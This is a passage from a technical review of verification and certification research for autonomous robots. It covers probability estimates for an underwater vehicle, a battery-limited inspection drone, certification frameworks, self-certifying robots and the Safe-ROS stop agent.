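These ranges show how much the average estimate changes with the prior, but they don't account for random variation in the sample. One of the seven true probabilities, 0.001, falls outside its estimated range of 0.0014 to 0.0032. The lower figure for catastrophic failure is also not a true minimum, because the calculation uses the same conservative upper estimate at both ends of the range. That estimate was 3.2 in 100,000, about three times the true value of 1 in 100,000, so the simulated vehicle was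 probably safer than even the lower figure suggests.

The researchers knew all the true probabilities, so they could have computed the correct chances for the mission and compared them with the ranges, but they do not report doing so. Every mission used the same true probabilities, so the experiment did not test how well the method works when the environment changes.

### A later version for cleaning mooring chains

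Several of the same researchers, with colleagues at York, extended the method with some further ORCA funding. In *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023) replaced steps with continuous time, so the model contains rates of events instead of probabilities per step. They derived lower as well as upper bounds for events not yet observed. The lower bounds are useful for welcome events, such as completing a difficult task for the first time.

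The simulated underwater vehicle inspects six chains that anchor floating wind turbines and cleans them where necessary. Before each cleaning attempt, it picks a plan that cleans the most chains while keeping the probability of catastrophic damage at or below 5% and staying within the remaining energy. In the reported run, the vehicle failed twice to clean the third chain. After each failure it updated its estimates, and fewer plans met both limits. It succeeded on the third attempt.

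For rare events, the analyst can state, for example, an 88% confidence that the damage rate is below some small limit, and no longer has to claim that failure might be impossible. This claim is easier to defend, but the upper bound eventually stops falling, however many missions pass without damage. Constructing the model also takes expertise, and even partial priors can be hard to obtain. Computing time is a further problem, since the number of possible plans doubles with each additional chain.

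### A drone that inspects a wind farm

The underwater study concentrates on uncertain probabilities and hardly models the vehicle's hardware. In *Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics*, Zhao, Osborne and colleagues (2019) instead assumed the probabilities and modelled one component, the battery, in more detail than earlier robot verification studies had.

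The drone is stationed at the centre of a wind farm with 36 turbines, arranged six by six and 500 metres apart. It follows a fixed route, spends 15 minutes inspecting each turbine and returns to base to recharge, which takes about an hour and a half. The researchers based the scenario and its figures on an industry survey project, but did not fly a drone.

The drone's battery loses about 0.2% of its capacity with each recharge, and its voltage drops as it empties, so it has to supply more current for the same power. In light wind, one inspection uses 3.6 ampere-hours (Ah) when the battery is nearly full, 4.0 Ah in the middle of its range and 4.5 Ah when it is nearly empty. Strong wind doubles the consumption. Earlier studies usually assumed that a battery has a fixed capacity and drains at a steady rate.

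The only random element is the wind, which may switch between light and strong before each action with a fixed probability. The drone also follows a safety rule. Before taking off, flying to a turbine or starting an inspection, it predicts how much charge will remain after the next inspection. If the predicted charge is below a set reserve, it goes back to recharge.

Zhao and colleagues compared four cases with a new 11 Ah battery:

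| Reserve | Chance that the wind switches | Probability of success | Expected time (minutes) | Expected recharges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1 | 1 | 4,700 | 42.7 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 0.91 | 3,886 | 34.6 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 1 | 7,483 | 72.2 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.89 | 5,622 | 53.1 |

Lowering the reserve from 30% to 25% cut the probability of success from 1 to 0.91, or to 0.89 in more changeable wind. It also made the mission considerably shorter, but part of that reduction is misleading because PRISM's averages include failed missions, which end early. With the 30% reserve, the more changeable wind sent the drone back to base far more often but did not endanger it. Even in the less changeable wind, the drone recharged more times than there are turbines, so some flights must have ended without an inspection.

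Running out of battery is the only failure in the model, so a success probability of 1 means only that the drone never runs out. The researchers set the failure probability of every action to zero, although they mention one in 10,000 as a realistic figure for landing. With roughly 44 landings in the first case, that failure rate alone would reduce the probability of success to about 0.996.

### Why a larger battery can be worse

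With the 30% reserve, the probability of success dipped for batteries between 12 and 13 Ah, although one would expect a larger battery to make the mission safer. The researchers published the trace of one failed run at 12.8 Ah, which shows what happened.

After 22 recharges, the battery could hold only 12.2 Ah. Taking off and flying to a far corner of the farm left 10.9 Ah. The wind then became strong. An inspection would use 7.2 Ah and leave 3.7 Ah, just over 30% of capacity. The safety rule allowed this, so the drone carried out the inspection. The flight back used 3.2 Ah, which left 0.5 Ah. Landing in strong wind at low voltage needs about 0.6 Ah, so the drone ran out of battery at its base.

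With a 12 Ah battery, the same calculation would have predicted a remaining charge of about 26%, and the drone would have turned back before the inspection. With 14 Ah, it would have inspected the turbine and still had enough charge to return. With a battery between these sizes, the drone would go ahead with the inspection but not have enough charge to return safely.

The dip occurs because the safety rule does not calculate how much charge the return journey needs and relies on the reserve to cover it. From a far corner in strong wind, 30% of a 12.2 Ah battery is slightly too little. The 11 Ah battery's perfect score therefore does not show that a 30% reserve is safe in general. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that a higher reserve removes the dip, but a rule that included the flight home would address the cause more directly.

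Simpler battery models do not show the dip. Depending on the voltage they assume, their expected mission times are up to 500 minutes lower or 1,500 minutes higher than the detailed model's. The detailed model is still a first approximation, with two wind strengths and three voltage levels. The researchers suggest rerunning the analysis with fresh battery data while the drone recharges, because it can then use the base's computers.

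### Where probabilistic model checking stands now

Probabilistic model checking is now widely used. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) sorted about 400 publications that apply it to subjects ranging from network protocols and airbags to pacemakers. In robotics, they see a clear shift from checking a finished controller to generating one that meets a specification. To generate a controller, researchers use Markov decision processes, which are Markov chains with choices added, and software looks for the choices that give the best guaranteed result.

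Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a real-world trial in which an underwater vehicle collected data from a network of sensors. Its plans, generated with the help of probabilistic model checking, outperformed existing plans designed by hand. The trial is better evidence of practical use than either ORCA study, but it measured the vehicle's performance and did not test a predicted probability of catastrophic failure.

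Researchers are also still working on the underwater study's main problem, which is that the exact probabilities are unknown. Standard tools now support models that use ranges of probabilities, as Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial for Storm, another leading model checker. The underwater study estimated each transition separately, whereas Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, use known connections between transitions. In their example, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable satellite channels, so observations in one place also help to predict communication elsewhere. They obtained substantially tighter ranges from the same data, although they had to approximate the calculation because the exact version is hard.

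Priors remain difficult to set. In *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, Gerasimou and Zhao (2026) argue that experts struggle to give a probability for a single transition inside a model. They propose asking about observable outcomes, such as the share of the last 200 missions that succeeded, and inferring the transition probabilities from the answers. This requires a record of similar missions, which operators of a new robot in an unfamiliar environment may not have.

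## What the group proposed for certification

Before a robot can work in a regulated industry such as nuclear power, a regulator has to accept the evidence for it, such as a proof or a failure estimate. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) proposes how regulators, engineers and researchers could make certification possible for systems that make their own decisions.

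The paper is only loosely connected to ORCA. Fisher was the only one of its six authors at Liverpool, and the others worked in Italy, the US, Germany, New Zealand and the Netherlands. According to the acknowledgements, ORCA, RAIN and FAIR-SPACE provided only part of the support for Fisher's work.

### Regulations, standards and certification

Regulations are rules, policies and laws that a recognised authority sets to ensure safe design and operation. Standards are documents, usually written by expert panels, that give guidance on how to prove compliance. Certification is the independent check that a system complies with the regulations. In civil aviation, for example, developers usually get approval for their software by meeting the objectives of the DO-178C standard.

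Fisher and colleagues call certification a legal rather than a scientific assessment. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues explain that a certificate means the law can treat a system as "safe enough" and the remaining risk as acceptable. It does not guarantee safety, so a certified robot can still fail. A correct proof may also not earn a certificate if the regulator does not accept the method behind it. Luckcuck and colleagues accept that a regulator may want more than the code review they used for one of the nuclear rover's nodes.

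The general safety standard IEC 61508 already recommends formal methods for all but the least critical software, and DO-178C has a supplement on how to use them. But most standards give little guidance on autonomy. In hazard analysis, engineers usually assume that the hazards are finite, can be identified in advance, and will not change during the system's life. A robot that learns or works somewhere unfamiliar can violate all three assumptions.

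In 2020, the exceptions were few and recent. The British standard BS 8611 (2016) gives guidance on ethical hazards from robots, and the engineering body IEEE was drafting a series of standards on topics such as transparency and fail-safe design. Standards are also written in ordinary prose, which no tool could reliably turn into formulas. A 2019 IEEE document recommended that autonomous systems have "a high level of transparency", which is too vague to certify against.

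### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system's behaviour into three layers:

- **Reactions** are low-level responses to the environment, such as those of an autopilot.
- **Rules** are explicit instructions for normal situations, such as the rules of the air.
- **Principles** are general priorities for situations that the rules do not cover, or in which a rule may have to be broken. The aviation equivalent is airmanship, a pilot's ability to cope with the unexpected.

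In one of their examples, a drone is about to crash. A virtual boundary, or geofence, keeps it out of an unpopulated area, but it will come down among people unless it enters that area. A human operator should warn air traffic control and cross the boundary. In a fully autonomous drone, the principles layer would make this decision.

Separating the layers also helps investigators find out why a system broke a rule. A car may exceed the speed limit by mistake, because it has the wrong limit stored, or deliberately, because its software has determined that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. The law may not allow such a deliberate exception. According to Fisher and colleagues, German law at the time did not permit speeding even to save a life.

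They also reviewed which verification methods suit each layer:

| Method | Reactions | Rules | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Needs continuous models or coarse simplifications | Widely used | Used on BDI agents, including for ethical choices |
| Theorem proving | Used for aerospace systems and control stability | Widely used | Rare |
| Static analysis (automatic search of code for common faults) | Needs techniques for continuous physics | Main area of use | Needs techniques for complex reasoning |
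| Runtime verification | In use | Widely used | Used as a "governor" that vets the agent's choices |
| Testing | Common | Common | No proposals known to the authors |

Runtime verification detects violations only as they occur, which is too late for those that must never happen. Work on the principles layer was at an early stage. In one earlier study, Dennis, Fisher and others devised an ethical ranking of possible outcomes for a drone agent to use when it had no rule for its situation. Verification can establish that an agent follows such a ranking, but people still have to decide whether the ranking is right.

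The Mars and nuclear rovers have no principles layer, because their agents never consider whether to break a rule. To add one, developers would have to specify how the agent recognises an abnormal situation. Fisher and colleagues list this as a question to answer, but do not propose a general mechanism.

### What regulators would have to specify

Engineers cannot verify that a system is safe until someone has defined "safe". Fisher and colleagues ask regulators to state which rules the system must obey, what overall behaviour they expect and what must never happen. Prohibitions need particular care because people rarely write down what any human operator would know not to do. One of their examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients doses hundreds of times too high in at least six accidents between 1985 and 1987. A specification for such a machine should explicitly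 forbid it to deliver radiation unless hospital staff have activated it.

Regulators should also state how busy the system will be. Suppose the only requirement for an automated air traffic control system is that aircraft never come into conflict:

`□ no_conflict`

The system could satisfy this by grounding every aircraft. To rule that out, the regulator could add a second requirement:

`□(takeoff_request → ◇≤t clearance)`

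The system must grant every take-off request within a time t. The regulator would need to list exceptions, such as dangerous weather, and choose a value for t. If t is too short, the system may be unable to meet both requirements at a busy airport.

### Deriving requirements from human licences

When software takes over a job that regulators license, such as flying an aircraft or practising medicine, Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from the human licence. Developers would examine the skills the licence tests, the abilities applicants are assumed to have, the relevant laws and any justified exceptions to them, and the assumptions about the user built into the existing controls.

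The tested skills are the easiest to carry over, but they often need a different test. Assessors can use a simulator to check whether software can make the fine adjustments required to land a plane. A written exam would prove little, because software could store the answers without being able to apply them. Assessors would instead run scenarios that require the knowledge, or formally verify that the software always applies it. Some requirements would not apply. For example, assessors would not need to test landing skills or temperament in an autopilot that works only at cruising altitude.

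The method is much weaker where examiners take common sense for granted. A pilot will notice if a wing comes off, so no rule requires pilots to keep checking that both are attached. Software would need an explicit requirement to treat the loss of a wing as a fault and avoid any later manoeuvre that needs both wings. Aircraft also lack sensors for some obvious faults. When an engine exploded on Qantas flight 32 in 2010, it set off many seemingly unrelated alerts, and the pilot had to work out what had happened before landing safely.

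The method includes useful questions about these abilities, such as whether the job requires life experience, but no way to tell when the list of answers is complete. For example, nobody will write a requirement for handling a missing wing unless someone thinks of that situation. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that their process is only an outline and that unusual situations are particularly hard to anticipate. The process also requires a job that people are licensed to do, so it suits aircraft better than a Mars rover.

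### Seven examples and the regulators' difficulties

Fisher and colleagues applied the three layers to a robot vacuum cleaner, an automated trading system, a driverless train, an unmanned aircraft, a self-driving car, a personal assistant and a home-care robot. They described each system and roughly rated its potential harm and existing regulation, but did no new verification.

Some of the example systems do not need a principles layer. A vacuum cleaner that gets stuck can switch itself off. Trading systems act too fast to reason about principles. Formal verification is also of little use for them, because their developers know too little about competing systems to model the market.

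Railways are strictly regulated, but the rules do not cover higher levels of autonomy. Driverless underground trains in Nuremberg had run for over a decade without an accident. On today's railways, though, trackside equipment or a control centre gives each train permission to enter a section of track. It is unclear how anyone could approve a system in which the train made that decision itself. Several sets of rules could apply to home-care robots, because regulators may treat them as industrial robots, medical devices or ordinary electrical machines.

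Regulators would also have to get competing manufacturers to agree on common rules without revealing trade secrets, and deal with national laws that may conflict. They would need some agreement on what counts as ethical behaviour, and a way to decide whether they can trust the verification tools.

### Robots that check their own limits

A certificate depends on assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and both change after deployment. One response is the self-certifying robot, the subject of Robu, Flynn and Lane's one-page letter to *Nature*, *Train robots to self-certify their safe operation* (2018). Zhao and colleagues, using a definition from an industry review, describe it as a robot that continuously monitors its current and predicted performance and assesses that performance within a preset certification framework.

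An ORCA-funded 2018 paper by researchers at Liverpool and Heriot-Watt describes how robot "self-certification" might work. An outside body still certifies the robot first. The robot then checks whether it remains within the limits of that certificate and acts if it is about to leave them, but it cannot issue itself a new certificate. Fisher and colleagues adapt the term from the practice of letting manufacturers declare that their own products comply.

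The robot's agent would use four models:

- The safety model contains the limits and assumptions from the original certification.
- The self model describes the robot's components and how they should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the agent can conclude that it is faulty.
- The task model contains the robot's goals and schedule.
- The interaction model describes what the robot must tell people, and how.

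In their example, a drone must send its flight status to the user at least once a second. The self model defines a working antenna as follows:

`working(antenna) ⇔ (send ∧ receive)`

The antenna works if and only if the drone can both send and receive. When a health check finds that the antenna is damaged, the agent adds the belief that it is not working. A runtime monitor then infers that the drone cannot send and reports a safety violation. The agent may respond by finding another way to communicate or making an emergency landing.

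The monitor's conclusion does not follow from the formula. If the antenna is not working, the drone has lost the ability to send, receive, or both. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the drone may have lost only the ability to receive, in which case it can still meet the requirement. An early alarm may be sensible, but a monitor that treats it as proof of a violation could end a mission unnecessarily. The self model should describe sending and receiving separately.

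The paper sets out a design, not a working system. Its authors expected to write the first monitors by hand, because safety cases, the documents that argue for a system's safety, are long and informal. They also suggested using a model checker to verify that the agent always responds safely, no matter which components fail or when. Continuously updated estimates of failure, like the underwater vehicle's, could help keep the self model up to date. However, preset limits cover only the hazards someone has listed, so self-certification does not solve the problem of unforeseen hazards.

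### A separate safety agent

A more recent project, *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025), put a narrower form of self-monitoring on a real robot. It leaves normal driving to unverified ROS software and adds a small, verified agent that can stop the robot. All three authors work at Manchester, and their funding came from the university, the Royal Academy of Engineering and a later research project called CRADLE, not from ORCA.

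Their agent acts as a safety instrumented function, an established term in the nuclear, chemical and oil industries for a component that takes a set action when a dangerous condition arises. Here, the robot must stop immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The Gwendolen agent's only plan is to send a stop signal and record the belief `stopped` when it receives the belief `too_close`. A separate ROS node normally passes speed commands to the wheels, but after a stop signal it replaces them with zero.

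AJPF verified this property:

`□(B too_close → ◇B stopped)`

AJPF cannot handle deadlines, so the property uses "eventually" in place of "immediately". As with the earlier rovers, it covers only the agent's beliefs, not what the wheels do. A more basic problem is that the property may hold trivially. The verification environment printed in the paper supplies the belief `stopped` at random but never supplies `too_close`. If the full environment does not supply it either, the situation the property covers never arises.

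Benjumea and colleagues used Dafny to verify a model of the node that blocks the speed commands. In the model, the robot can move again only after the node receives a message cancelling the stop. But the agent code in the paper never sends such a message, and they write that driving resumes once the stop signals end. The Python node may therefore behave differently from the verified model.

The physical tests provide better evidence that the robot stops. In a laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold, although the paper does not give the number of trials or the stopping distances. In a simulated nuclear store, the agent intervened so often that the team had to adjust the route planner, and the agent still intervened several times afterwards.

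The two parts of the system shared a computer and a laser scanner, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a simple hardware cut-off could do the agent's present job. An agent would be more useful for a task such as guiding the robot back to the door, since stopping in a hazardous place is not necessarily safe. UK nuclear site operators or regulators would also have to accept AJPF and Dafny before anyone could use the system in practice.

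### Links with regulators and standards bodies

The group's closest documented link with a regulator is RAIN's *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments. It recommends that decision-making components be transparent and that engineers be able to trace requirements through to the finished robot. It also recommends placing an analysable "governor" between unpredictable software and the robot's actions, much as Safe-ROS later did.

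The publication record of *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* lists the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation as an author affiliation, and Policy@Manchester (2022) describes the work as a collaboration with partners there. This shows that people at the regulator helped write the advice, but not that the regulator adopted it. Contact continued in September 2024, when six regulatory and assurance bodies discussed the challenges with researchers at a workshop described in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025).

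Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher helped write a 2021 paper on the development of IEEE 7009, a standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous systems, which the standards body IEEE (2024) published in July 2024. Another co-author, Ken Wallace, chairs the standard's working group. In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, an introduction to the 505 sources in the group's evidence base, Wallace warns that a source's inclusion does not imply that it influenced the standard. The introduction cites the 2021 paper for background but does not mention the three layers or the licensing method, so it is not evidence that IEEE adopted either. In November 2024, IEEE authorised the working group to start on an extension, 7009.1, which will cover safety management and how to intervene when a system behaves abnormally.
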